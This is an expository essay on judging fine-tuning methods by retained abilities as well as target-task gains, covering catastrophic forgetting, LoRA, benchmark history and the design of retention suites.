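# Judging fine-tuning methods by what a model keeps as well as what it learns

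## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the two results to measure

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a chosen task or subject, called the target task. To make a general language model better at answering medical questions, for example, a developer can train it on several thousand of them with worked answers. The same training can make the model worse at things it did well before, such as following instructions or recalling facts. Evaluations of fine-tuning methods have mostly reported accuracy on the target task. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PEFT-Arena* that this overlooks what the model loses. The alternative is to measure two results: how much the model improves at the target task, and how well it still performs on the abilities it already had, called its retained performance or retention.

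### Pretrained models and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that each layer multiplies its inputs by. Even a fairly small current model has several billion weights, most of them in large tables called matrices.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For language models, the loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A correct token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.5 adds about 0.7. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

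Pretraining is this procedure carried out on a very large and general collection of text. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with senators, executive orders and calendar facts, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further to be an assistant, answered in two sentences and stopped. Either kind of model can be fine-tuned further. Here, "starting model" means the model just before the fine-tuning under study.

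A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that measures one property of a model. For example, GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with 1,319 grade-school word problems, and HumanEval tests programming with 164 short problems. A HumanEval problem counts as solved only if the model's program passes every check. The score on a benchmark is usually the percentage of correct answers. A rise from 40% to 50% is a rise of 10 percentage points (pp), or 25% in relative terms. A retention suite is a group of benchmarks that measures retention.

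### Ways of fine-tuning

A developer planning a fine-tuning run has to decide where the training answers come from and which weights to update. Any source of answers can go with any choice of weights.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the answers exist beforehand. People or another model have written them, and the training raises the probability that the model will reproduce them token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the tokens of the answer and skips those of the question. For a question x with the answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

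loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the model's probability for the next answer token and the sum runs over every answer token of every training example.

On-policy training uses answers that the model produces during training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare the losses of SFT and reinforcement learning. Both contain the log probability of an answer, but SFT takes the answer from a fixed outside source, while reinforcement learning takes it from the model's current output and multiplies its log probability by a factor based on how good the answer was compared with the others to the same question. If one of four sampled answers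 is right, it gets a positive factor and the three wrong ones get negative factors. Self-distillation, in which a version of the model acts as its own teacher, is also on-policy when the training answers come from the model as it trains. Lambert notes that part of the literature uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers from an earlier saved version of the same model.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argued in *LoRA* that it required too much storage and computing. Each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original, which for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, meant storing 350 gigabytes for every new task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of weights, often newly added ones, and leaves the rest fixed. Their own PEFT method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduced the storage needed for each task to about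 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

LoRA has become the most used PEFT method. In the notation of Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, it replaces a weight matrix W with

W + γAB

Here W has d rows and k columns, and it stays fixed throughout. Training adjusts only A, which has d rows and r columns, and B, which has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the sum works entry by entry. The number r is the rank, and γ is a scaling factor, usually a constant α divided by r. B starts out filled with zeros, which makes AB zero as well, so training begins from exactly the starting model. (Hu and colleagues use the two letters the other way round and write the product as BA.)

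Full fine-tuning may change all 16,777,216 weights in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. At rank 16, LoRA trains 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights in A and another 65,536 in B, a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the number in the original matrix. This share grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 12.5% at rank 256. The rank also limits how the update can change the layer's output. For any input, AB adds a weighted sum of the columns of A, so at rank 16 the update can change the output in at most 16 independent directions out of 4096.

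Keeping W fixed does not guarantee that LoRA preserves the old abilities, because after training every input passes through W + γAB, whether or not it relates to the target task. Subtracting γAB restores the starting model exactly but also removes the new ability, so retention has to be measured with the update in place.

### Why training on one task can damage another

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let its output be w₁a + w₂b for the inputs a and b, and let both weights be 1. In the old task, the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and they do. In the new task, the inputs (1, 0) should give 3, but the model gives 1. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because b is zero and w₂ doesn't affect the output. The model now solves the new task, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks,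 but the loss on the new task is zero for either pair, so minimizing it does not favor the pair that also solves the old task.

In language models, as in this toy example, the tasks share weights and the loss has no term for the old ability. The SFT loss above sums only over examples of the target task. If a change to the weights makes medical answers slightly more probable but spoils the model's arithmetic, the loss goes down and the training program keeps the change. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) likewise explain that adjusting the weights for a new task is likely to push them away from the values that were best for earlier tasks. They add that the same network can learn both tasks if the training examples alternate, so a shortage of capacity is not the cause.

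Plain fine-tuning has no term in its training objective that rewards a model for keeping its earlier abilities, but a developer can add one. Reinforcement learning had lowered the scores of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on public language benchmarks. Lambert recounts that OpenAI added a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

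Training a neural network on a new task can erase what it learned before, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989. Earlier researchers had expected only mild damage. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 addition sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

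People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. Because of this contrast, McCloskey and Cohen called their finding catastrophic interference, now more commonly known as "catastrophic forgetting". Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 for networks of other types and sizes.

The addition experiment is a poor basis for predicting how a modern language model will behave, because its network was tiny and knew only the first 17 sums. French also reports work from the 1990s by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, who first trained their networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain and found that later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. Pretraining on a vast body of text resembles their set-up more than it resembles McCloskey and Cohen's, which gives some reason to expect partial rather than total losses.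 From here on, "forgetting" means a fall in the score on a retention suite, or on earlier tasks, after fine-tuning, whether or not the knowledge behind the score is gone.

Forgetting is one half of an older problem, the stability–plasticity dilemma, which van de Ven and colleagues trace to Stephen Grossberg's work of 1982. Plasticity is the ability to learn something new, and stability is the ability to keep what has already been learned. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) write in *The stability-plasticity dilemma* that a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it has stored, while one with too much stability cannot learn properly. The dilemma describes a tension between the two but does not determine how much of one must be lost to gain more of the other. The two-weight model had a solution that worked for both tasks, and training on a new task sometimes even improves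 performance on an old one, although van de Ven and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve with neural networks.

### Two scores, before and after

Suppose a firm wants to use a model to answer questions about tax law. The target test has 200 tax questions, and the starting model gets 80 right, or 40%. The retention suite has 1,000 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions, and the starting model gets 600 right, or 60%. The firm tries four fine-tuning methods, each starting from the same model.

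| | Target score | Retention score | Change in target | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 60% | | |
| Method 1 | 55% | 58% | +15 pp | −2 pp |
| Method 2 | 55% | 45% | +15 pp | −15 pp |
| Method 3 | 40% | 60% | 0 pp | 0 pp |
| Method 4 | 65% | 50% | +25 pp | −10 pp |

Methods 1 and 2 are equal on target score alone, since the model correctly answers 30 more tax questions after training with either one. But on the retention suite, it loses 20 correct answers with Method 1 and 150 with Method 2. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with two PEFT methods, orthogonal fine-tuning and MiSS. The model reached a target score of 46.93% with both, but its general score fell by 2.60 pp with orthogonal fine-tuning and by 14.20 pp with MiSS.

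Retention alone is no better as a criterion, because it ranks Method 3 first, and Method 3 retained everything only because it learned nothing. Setting the size of the training steps to zero would give the same result, as would running LoRA with B held at its starting value. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that models which change less in fine-tuning also forget less. They wanted to know whether one method forgets less than another at a similar target score.

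Combining the two scores into one number can again hide what a model lost. Methods 2 and 3 both have a plain average of 50% across target and retention, although one model learned a good deal and lost just as much while the other never changed. A different weighting would separate them, but someone would have to decide how many lost answers about general knowledge a correct answer about tax is worth.

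Some comparisons have a clear winner even when the two scores are kept separate. Method 1 is better than Method 2 because it has the same target score and better retention. Neither Method 1 nor Method 4 is clearly better, since Method 4 scores 10 pp higher on tax questions but 8 pp lower on the retention suite. Results like these, where a better score on one measure requires accepting a worse score on the other, form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Method 3 is also on the curve, at the high-retention end, because no other method keeps all 600 answers.

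## Why target-task accuracy became the main criterion, and the case for a second

The habit of reporting one score in fine-tuning research dates from a period when each fine-tuned model did only one job. In 2018 and 2019, researchers usually trained a separate copy of a pretrained model on each task. If the copy trained on film reviews could no longer tell whether two questions meant the same thing, it didn't matter, because another copy handled that task. Now one model often handles many kinds of requests, so losing an ability affects the people who use it.

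### A separate copy for every task

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, became the standard test of that period. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to favor models that share knowledge across tasks, so they included some tasks with very little training data. The training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000. They expected models trained from scratch on a single task to eventually fall behind. In their trials, models trained on all the tasks together did slightly better than models trained on each task separately.

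GLUE's rules still let a team submit nine unrelated models, and pretraining soon made separate copies of one model the winning approach. *BERT* (2018), the paper on a language model that Google released later that year, fine-tunes a separate model for each task, starting each from the same pretrained weights. The models did share knowledge across tasks, as GLUE's designers had hoped, but that sharing came from pretraining. Once fine-tuning began, each copy needed to keep only what helped with its own task.

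Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that BERT scored 80.2 on GLUE, against 66.5 for a system based on ELMo, an earlier pretrained model. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1, so they released SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks with the same basic design. Its rules explicitly allow systems to share no weights between tasks. For their own baseline, they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task and left training a joint model to future work.

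Bryan McCann and colleagues had already published a stricter benchmark, decaNLP, in 2018. It turned ten tasks into question answering and prohibited weights that served only one of them, so a model that got better at one task by getting worse at another would have lost points on the second. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues described decaNLP as more ambitious but less immediately practical, and most researchers adopted GLUE. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticizes how GLUE then became a general marker of progress in language processing. GLUE's leaderboard average could come from nine specialist models, so a high average did not mean that any single model could do all nine tasks.

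Research on images followed a similar design. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, wanted to know which ways of pretraining an image model give the best start for new tasks. Their benchmark, VTAB, has 19 tasks, from naming flowers to detecting tumor tissue and estimating the distance to the nearest car. For each task they took a fresh copy of the pretrained network, fine-tuned all of it on 1,000 labeled examples and measured its accuracy on that task. In simplified notation, the score of a pretraining method is

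score = average over tasks T of (accuracy on T after training on 1,000 examples of T)

Most of the 18 methods they compared had pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs. A network pretrained with all of the ImageNet labels averaged 65.6%, and one with no pretraining averaged 42.1%. The formula does not include whether a network could still recognize ImageNet photographs after learning to detect tumors. That omission was reasonable because they varied the pretraining and used the same fine-tuning procedure throughout. Measuring what a network retains matters more in a study that compares fine-tuning procedures.

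### One test set and one ranking

A single target score is also convenient. Many of the test sets are small, so running a fine-tuned model on them takes little time. SuperGLUE's test of pronoun reference, for example, has 146 examples, and one of its inference tests has 250. Each task gives one number, and the average of those numbers is used to rank the systems.

Even this average requires choosing weights. Wang and colleagues weighted all SuperGLUE tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Adding retention makes the choice harder, since a leaderboard has to rank one method first even when one learns more and the other retains more.

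*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 32 models on VTAB and compared the full ranking with rankings from subsets of the 19 tasks. The order depended on which tasks were averaged, so a model could rank first partly because of the tasks the benchmark's designers selected. Since a single ranking already depends on that choice, adding a second criterion would not make an otherwise objective ranking subjective.

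### Forgetting as a cause of low target scores

Researchers of the period knew about forgetting, but they worried about it mainly because it could make a model worse at the target task, as Howard and Ruder (2018) explain in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Their method, ULMFiT, starts with a language model pretrained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continues training it on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally turns it into a classifier. They write that changing the weights too aggressively in the last stage wipes out the benefit of the pretraining.

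ULMFiT uses three precautions against this. First, the lower layers of the network, which hold more general information, take smaller training steps than the upper ones. Each layer's step size is that of the layer above divided by 2.6. Second, the step size for the whole network rises briefly at the start and then falls until training ends. Third, in the classifier stage, training starts with only the top layer and includes one more layer after each pass through the data.

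Howard and Ruder judged these measures by the classifier's error on held-out examples of the target task. Their datasets included film reviews (IMDb), questions to sort by type (TREC-6), and news articles to sort by topic (AG).

| Classifier training | IMDb error | TREC-6 error | AG error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |
| Plain full fine-tuning | 6.87% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
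| ULMFiT | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

Plain full fine-tuning reached its lowest IMDb error after the first pass through the data, after which the error rose. Howard and Ruder attribute the rise to overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't apply to new ones, and to the loss of knowledge from pretraining. The error curve doesn't show how much each contributed. A test of how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text would have helped, but they didn't need one because their goal was a good classifier, and ULMFiT produced a better one than plain full fine-tuning did.

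Other papers also inferred forgetting from performance on the target task. *FinBERT* (2019), which adapts BERT to classify the sentiment of financial news, treats a sudden rise in validation loss as a possible sign of catastrophic forgetting. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Transfer Learning from Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reports that its method, SiATL, mitigates forgetting, because classification improved when the model kept training on language modeling alongside the new task. Both papers measure forgetting only where it harms the new task, so they would miss the loss of an ability that the task doesn't use.

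### How PEFT papers evaluated themselves

The first widely used PEFT methods were meant to match the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training fewer weights, and their inventors evaluated them on accuracy and the number of trained weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small new layers, called adapters, into BERT and trained little else. Their main chart plots accuracy against the number of trained weights. On GLUE, adapters scored 80.0 and full fine-tuning 80.4. On 17 further classification tasks, adapters averaged 73.3% and full fine-tuning 73.7%. Nine fully fine-tuned copies of BERT took up nine times the storage of the original model, while one BERT with nine sets of adapters took up 1.3 times the storage of the original.

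The case for adapters also included a claim about forgetting. Because the original weights never change and each task has its own adapters, the system has "perfect memory of previous tasks". This is true of the whole collection, since anyone can take out the adapters for task five and put back those for task two. But the claim does not cover what BERT can do while the adapters for task five are in place, and the comparisons with full fine-tuning did not measure that either.

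Hu and colleagues evaluated LoRA in much the same way. On GLUE, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 87.2 when LoRA trained 0.3 million weights and 86.4 when full fine-tuning trained all 125 million. They then tested GPT-3 on three target tasks, with LoRA training 4.7 million weights. LoRA scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and 91.7% on inference between sentences, against 89.5%. It also did slightly better than full fine-tuning at summarizing conversations.

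The LoRA paper also compared methods on speed. Adapter layers lengthen the path through the network, and on GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, Houlsby's design made short single requests about 30% slower. LoRA's update can be added into the original weights, so it causes no delay. Both papers thus compared methods on more than accuracy, but the extra criteria were storage and computing requirements. For BERT and RoBERTa, this left out little that mattered, since the fine-tuned copies only had to output labels. But GPT-3 could already perform many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, and the main LoRA experiments do not measure whether it still could after learning to write database queries.

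The pattern has lasted. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Bench*, offer a unified comparison of seven PEFT methods on 27 datasets, including mathematics and programming. In the 2025 version of the paper, which covers six methods, Belanec and colleagues conclude that performance on the target tasks should not be the only criterion. Their second criterion is efficiency, which they combine with performance in one number:

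PSCP = P × (1 + Mₚ/Cₚ)^−βₚ × (1 + M_f/C_f)^−β_f × (1 + Mₘ/Cₘ)^−βₘ

P is the average target score. The three M values are the number of trained weights, the extra computation when the model answers, and the memory used in training. Each C is a reference value they consider too high for that measure, and each β sets how much the measure counts. They set every β to 1 and Cₚ, the reference value for trained weights, to 500 million. LoRA trained 14.7 million weights, so its score is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.029), or about 0.97. LNTuning, which trains only the weights that rescale values between layers, trained 0.27 million, so its score barely changed. LNTuning came first with 60.19 to LoRA's 60.08, although LoRA had the better average target score, 80.1 to 77.8. With a lower β for trained weights, LoRA came first.

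Neither P nor the penalties measure abilities outside the dataset a model trained on, which fits the complaint of Huang and colleagues that evaluations overlook retention. One of PEFT-Bench's results suggests that this omission matters. The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, solved 79.2% of the GSM8K word problems. After training on GSM8K itself, it solved fewer with each of the six methods, and only 69.1% with LoRA. The benchmark detected this drop because GSM8K was the target task. If training on film reviews had done similar damage to the model's arithmetic, the benchmark would not have recorded it.

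### Two early measurements of what fine-tuning cost

InstructGPT is an early case in which developers measured more than performance on their target task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to give the kind of answers that people prefer, using SFT on about 13,000 prompts and then reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Their main measure of success on the target task was how often human raters preferred one model's answers to another's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

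They also ran public language benchmarks, where models trained with reinforcement learning scored below GPT-3 on four tests in particular. In SQuAD and DROP, a model answers questions about a given passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The fourth test was translation from French to English. They called such losses an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to follow its users' intentions had weakened other abilities.

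Their remedy was to mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The training program then maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β log( P(y|x) / P_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log P(z) ]

In the first part, x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the score that a second model, trained on human ratings, gives the answer. The term with β penalizes the model for answering such prompts differently from the SFT model. In the last part, z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight on predicting such passages well. The version without the pretraining mix has γ = 0.

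The regressions appeared even though the β term was already in place. That term compares the model with its earlier version on customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly limit changes elsewhere, such as in translating French. Adding the pretraining text greatly reduced the losses on the four tests and made little overall difference to the raters' preferences. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, though, the larger models with the mix did slightly worse than those without it. The raters' preferences alone would not have shown that the pretraining text was needed.

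A second early case comes from image recognition. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with their captions, can sort photographs into categories given only the category names and no labeled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy on ImageNet photographs but can lower the accuracy it already had on images that differ from them, a difference known as distribution shift.

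*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a repair called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the starting model and the fine-tuned model:

w = (1 − α) w_start + α w_fine-tuned

Here α lies between 0 and 1. The two-weight model from the previous section shows why averaging the weights might seem unpromising. Its weights were (1, 1) before training and (3, 1) afterwards, and the point halfway between them is (2, 1). With these weights, the model answers 2 on the new task, where 3 is right, and 3 on the old task, where 2 is right. Averaging therefore halves the error that training caused on the old task, but also loses half of the improvement on the new one.

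CLIP did much better. Averaging the weights gave 4 to 6 percentage points higher accuracy under distribution shift than earlier fine-tuning methods, with the same or better ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy under shift was also 1 to 9 points higher than the starting model's. For BASIC-L, another such model, averaging raised accuracy on shifted images by 2 to 11 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points over plain fine-tuning.

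Shifted images test the same skill under changed conditions, so accuracy on them measures a narrower kind of retention than InstructGPT's reading and translation results. But it is strong evidence that plain fine-tuning's loss of accuracy on those images could be avoided by a change to the weights that took little compute and didn't reduce accuracy on the target task. Researchers who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have had little reason to search for such a change.

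### The case for a second criterion

The main reason to measure retention is that people use models differently now. Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers by purpose. Open-ended writing made up 45.6%, answering general questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and summarization 4.2%, and the rest was split among rewriting and several smaller uses. If OpenAI had fine-tuned its model for summarization and tested only that, the test would have covered 4.2% of the requests. A one-point gain in summarization could have come with a loss in everything else, and most customers would have noticed the loss before the gain.

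Developers also update models repeatedly. Suppose a model scores 60% on a retention suite, and each of five updates adds a new skill but lowers that score by 3 percentage points. After all five, the score is 45%. A developer who tests each update only on its own target task sees five successes, and no single update looks harmful enough to reject. Houlsby and colleagues designed adapters for this kind of use, with a stream of tasks arriving from cloud customers. Research on continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, has its own measures of such losses.

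The losses are also hard to infer from target-test results. InstructGPT models trained with and without the pretraining mix got similar ratings from people but different results on the public benchmarks. A test can only detect changes in the answers to its own questions, so a target test with more questions of the same kind would measure the target task more precisely but still miss losses on other tasks.

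### Objections

A company that uses a model only to sort invoices has no reason to care whether the model can still write poetry. In such a case, a retention requirement can even do harm. If the firm in the earlier tax example needs only answers like those in its tax test, it should choose Method 4, which learned the most, even though Method 1 forgot less.

A model with a narrow purpose may still depend on abilities that its test doesn't cover. CLIP was used for a single job, recognizing what is in a picture, and plain fine-tuning made it less reliable on pictures that differed from those it was tuned on. A tax assistant that writes its answers in full also has to understand clumsy questions, do arithmetic and follow a request to be brief. Its developer can test these abilities without testing whether it can write poetry.

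Another objection is that an adapter or LoRA update can be switched off if it damages something. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can subtract one LoRA update from the weights and add another, which takes little time or memory. With full fine-tuning, the operator can keep the old model on another machine, though this costs more. In either case, no ability is permanently lost as long as somebody knows which task each request belongs to.

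Switching updates on and off is a good way to protect old abilities between tasks, but it does not help when a single request mixes tasks. For example, a customer may ask for an explanation of a tax rule as a polite letter in French. The French may suffer if the tax update is on, but the model lacks the tax training if it is off. Switching also requires a program to sort requests by task, and that program will sometimes choose wrongly. Hu and colleagues add that once an operator has merged an update into the weights, it is not straightforward to process requests for different tasks in the same batch. Keeping the updates separate avoids this problem but makes the model somewhat slower.

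A more serious objection is that a retention suite may test abilities no user needs. The best evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues. Public benchmarks favor classification and question answering because a program can grade them, but these tasks made up only about 18% of their customers' prompts, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. This suggests that a model can be well prepared for benchmark questions and still give answers people like less, so a drop on SQuAD need not mean that users are worse off.

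The objection concerns which abilities to include in the suite. Target benchmarks have the same weakness, as *The Benchmark Lottery* found with VTAB, but researchers still measure target performance. Ouyang and colleagues described the tests behind the four regressions as tasks "we may care about" and changed their training to recover the scores. The objection does rule out treating the average of any convenient set of benchmarks as a measure of everything a model has kept. Reporting each ability separately lets readers ignore the ones they don't need.

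Wide testing also costs more than a small laboratory could afford for every idea. Belanec and colleagues put the computing for PEFT-Bench at about 3,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, with estimated emissions of 550 kilograms of carbon dioxide. They describe five runs for each of six methods on 27 datasets, or 810 runs in total.

But those hours include training, which a retention test doesn't require. The developer already has the fine-tuned model and only has to run it on more questions. The starting model needs testing only once, however many methods are compared. PEFT-Bench already contains most of the material for a retention suite, since a model trained to classify film reviews could also be tested on GSM8K, and vice versa. Testing becomes a serious burden when a developer scores dozens of training settings for retention, or when people have to grade long answers. The developer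 could limit the work by running a small suite on every trial and a wide one on the final candidates.

Researchers have used more computation for other comparisons they considered necessary. Houlsby and colleagues checked that their BERT results were competitive by running a week-long automated search for rival models on 30 machines for each of 17 tasks.

### Which deployments need a retention score

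Target accuracy is enough when a model has one narrow output and its test resembles the inputs it will receive. This is true of a film-review classifier that returns "positive" or "negative", and of a set of adapters in a system that always selects the right one. If the inputs are likely to change, as with photographs from new cameras, the developer should also test the same task under changed conditions. In none of these cases does the developer need to test general knowledge or translation.

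A general assistant needs a retention score because its users ask for much more than any one target task. So does a model that will go through several rounds of fine-tuning, since small losses can add up even if no single round looks bad. The developer of a chatbot with one subject needs to know whether it still follows instructions and reasons correctly about that subject, but can accept losses in abilities its users will never need.

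Unlike these developers, the inventor of a new fine-tuning method cannot foresee everything it will be used for. Some people will use it to build classifiers and others to build assistants. If a paper reports only target accuracy, only those building classifiers can use it to choose well. Reporting target and retention scores separately serves both groups, since readers who need only the target score can ignore the other.

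## Choosing the abilities a fine-tuned model should keep

A retention score covers only the abilities in the retention suite, so a developer has to choose those abilities before comparing methods. The choice can decide whether a model appears to have forgotten anything. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from the American bar exam, and tested nine kinds of ability before and after. The model's average score fell by 0.4 percentage points on two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, but by 9.9 points across all nine abilities.

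### What a test needs in order to show a loss

The starting model must score well above chance on a test, because otherwise its score can't drop much. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so a model that starts at 28% can lose everything it knew about the subject and drop by only 3 percentage points.

The number of answer options also affects how far a score can fall when a model loses an ability. The starting model in the bar exam experiment scored 72% on MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and 71% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to and gives two options. That was 47 pp above chance on MMLU but only 21 pp above chance on WinoGrande, so a complete loss of the ability would lower the WinoGrande score less than half as much. The same model started at 21.5% on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get around a model's refusals, so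 even total failure there would lower a nine-part average by just 2.4 pp.

The fine-tuning data must not contain the test questions. If it does, the model can memorize the answers, and its score may rise even as the ability being tested gets worse. Joshi and colleagues removed 44 of the 1,194 questions in their bar exam test because the same questions appeared word for word in the training data. Many of the remaining 1,150 were still rewordings of training questions, so the researchers describe the target score as a mixture of recall and generalization. This overlap inflates the measured gain on a target test, and in a retention suite it would hide the loss of an ability.

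A retention test should also cover a different subject from the target task. The arithmetic problems in GSM8K are a suitable retention test for a model trained on medicine, but for a model trained on mathematics they are closer to a second test of the target task. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on MMLU, they left MMLU out of the retention average.

The suite also has to cover what users rely on, which is harder to check. Shenfeld and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for the skills a model should preserve, and such tests are useful only to the extent that they resemble real use. A developer could take a few hundred real requests and list the abilities each one requires. Each ability then needs a test, which the developer has to write for those that have no public test.

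Users of an assistant mostly rely on answers it writes itself, but many benchmarks only require it to pick an option. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, at the highest learning rate they tried (which sets the size of the training steps), scores on tests with written answers fell by about 20 to 49 percentage points, depending on the target task and training method, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8 points. Multiple-choice tests alone would have missed most of the damage, whether or not the model had lost the knowledge behind the answers.

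### Five suites compared

Published suites range from three tests to 28. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) has the widest suite and also reviews 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models. Nine of those studies tested factual knowledge, but none tested whether a model still used software tools correctly, cited the right sources or kept to what it had agreed earlier in a conversation.

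| Study | Retention suite | Includes refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 3 multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (plausible continuations), WinoGrande (pronouns), ARC-Challenge (school science) | No |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 6 tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU (57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following instructions), HumanEval (programming) | No |
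| Huang and colleagues | 3 tests: IFEval, Natural Questions (facts), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | 9 categories: the six abilities above, with a larger programming test, plus MATH (mathematics), WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) and WildGuardTest (harmful requests) | Yes |
| Thede and colleagues | 28 benchmarks with 52 measures, including conversation, tool use, citation, other languages and style | Yes |

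The bar exam model lets us compare several of these suites on the same training run. Its scores in the nine categories were as follows.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 71.0% | 71.2% | +0.2 pp |
| MMLU | 71.8% | 71.6% | −0.2 pp |
| HellaSwag | 62.0% | 60.9% | −1.1 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 39.3% | −8.6 pp |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 10.7% | −10.9 pp |
| WildGuardTest | 77.2% | 65.2% | −12.0 pp |
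| Programming | 60.1% | 45.4% | −14.7 pp |
| MATH | 72.3% | 52.9% | −19.4 pp |
| IFEval | 73.3% | 50.4% | −22.9 pp |
| Average of nine | 61.9% | 51.9% | −9.9 pp |

The average loss on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two of the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used, is 0.4 pp. The loss on the six abilities that Shenfeld and colleagues tested is 7.9 pp. Huang and colleagues also used three tests, but one of them was IFEval, and the drop in that score alone would have lowered a three-test average by 7.6 pp. The variety of the tests therefore matters more here than their number. Huang and colleagues ran six further tests, including HumanEval, HellaSwag and MMLU, and report that the results agreed with their three-test average.

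### CapTrack's three groups of abilities

Thede and colleagues argue that accuracy is too narrow a measure for a model that people talk to. They broaden "forgetting" to include any systematic change from the starting model that harms its abilities, its default behavior or its reliability in following instructions. CapTrack has a group of tests for each of these three areas.

| Group | What it covers |
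|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do with a suitable prompt | Knowledge and skills, reasoning, use of a supplied text, avoiding unsupported claims, and coping with reworded questions, unfamiliar domains and other languages |
| WILL: what the model does by default | Willingness to answer, how much information it includes, length and formatting |
| HOW: how the model carries out instructions | Obeying constraints, output format, tool use, consistency over several turns, long texts and citations |

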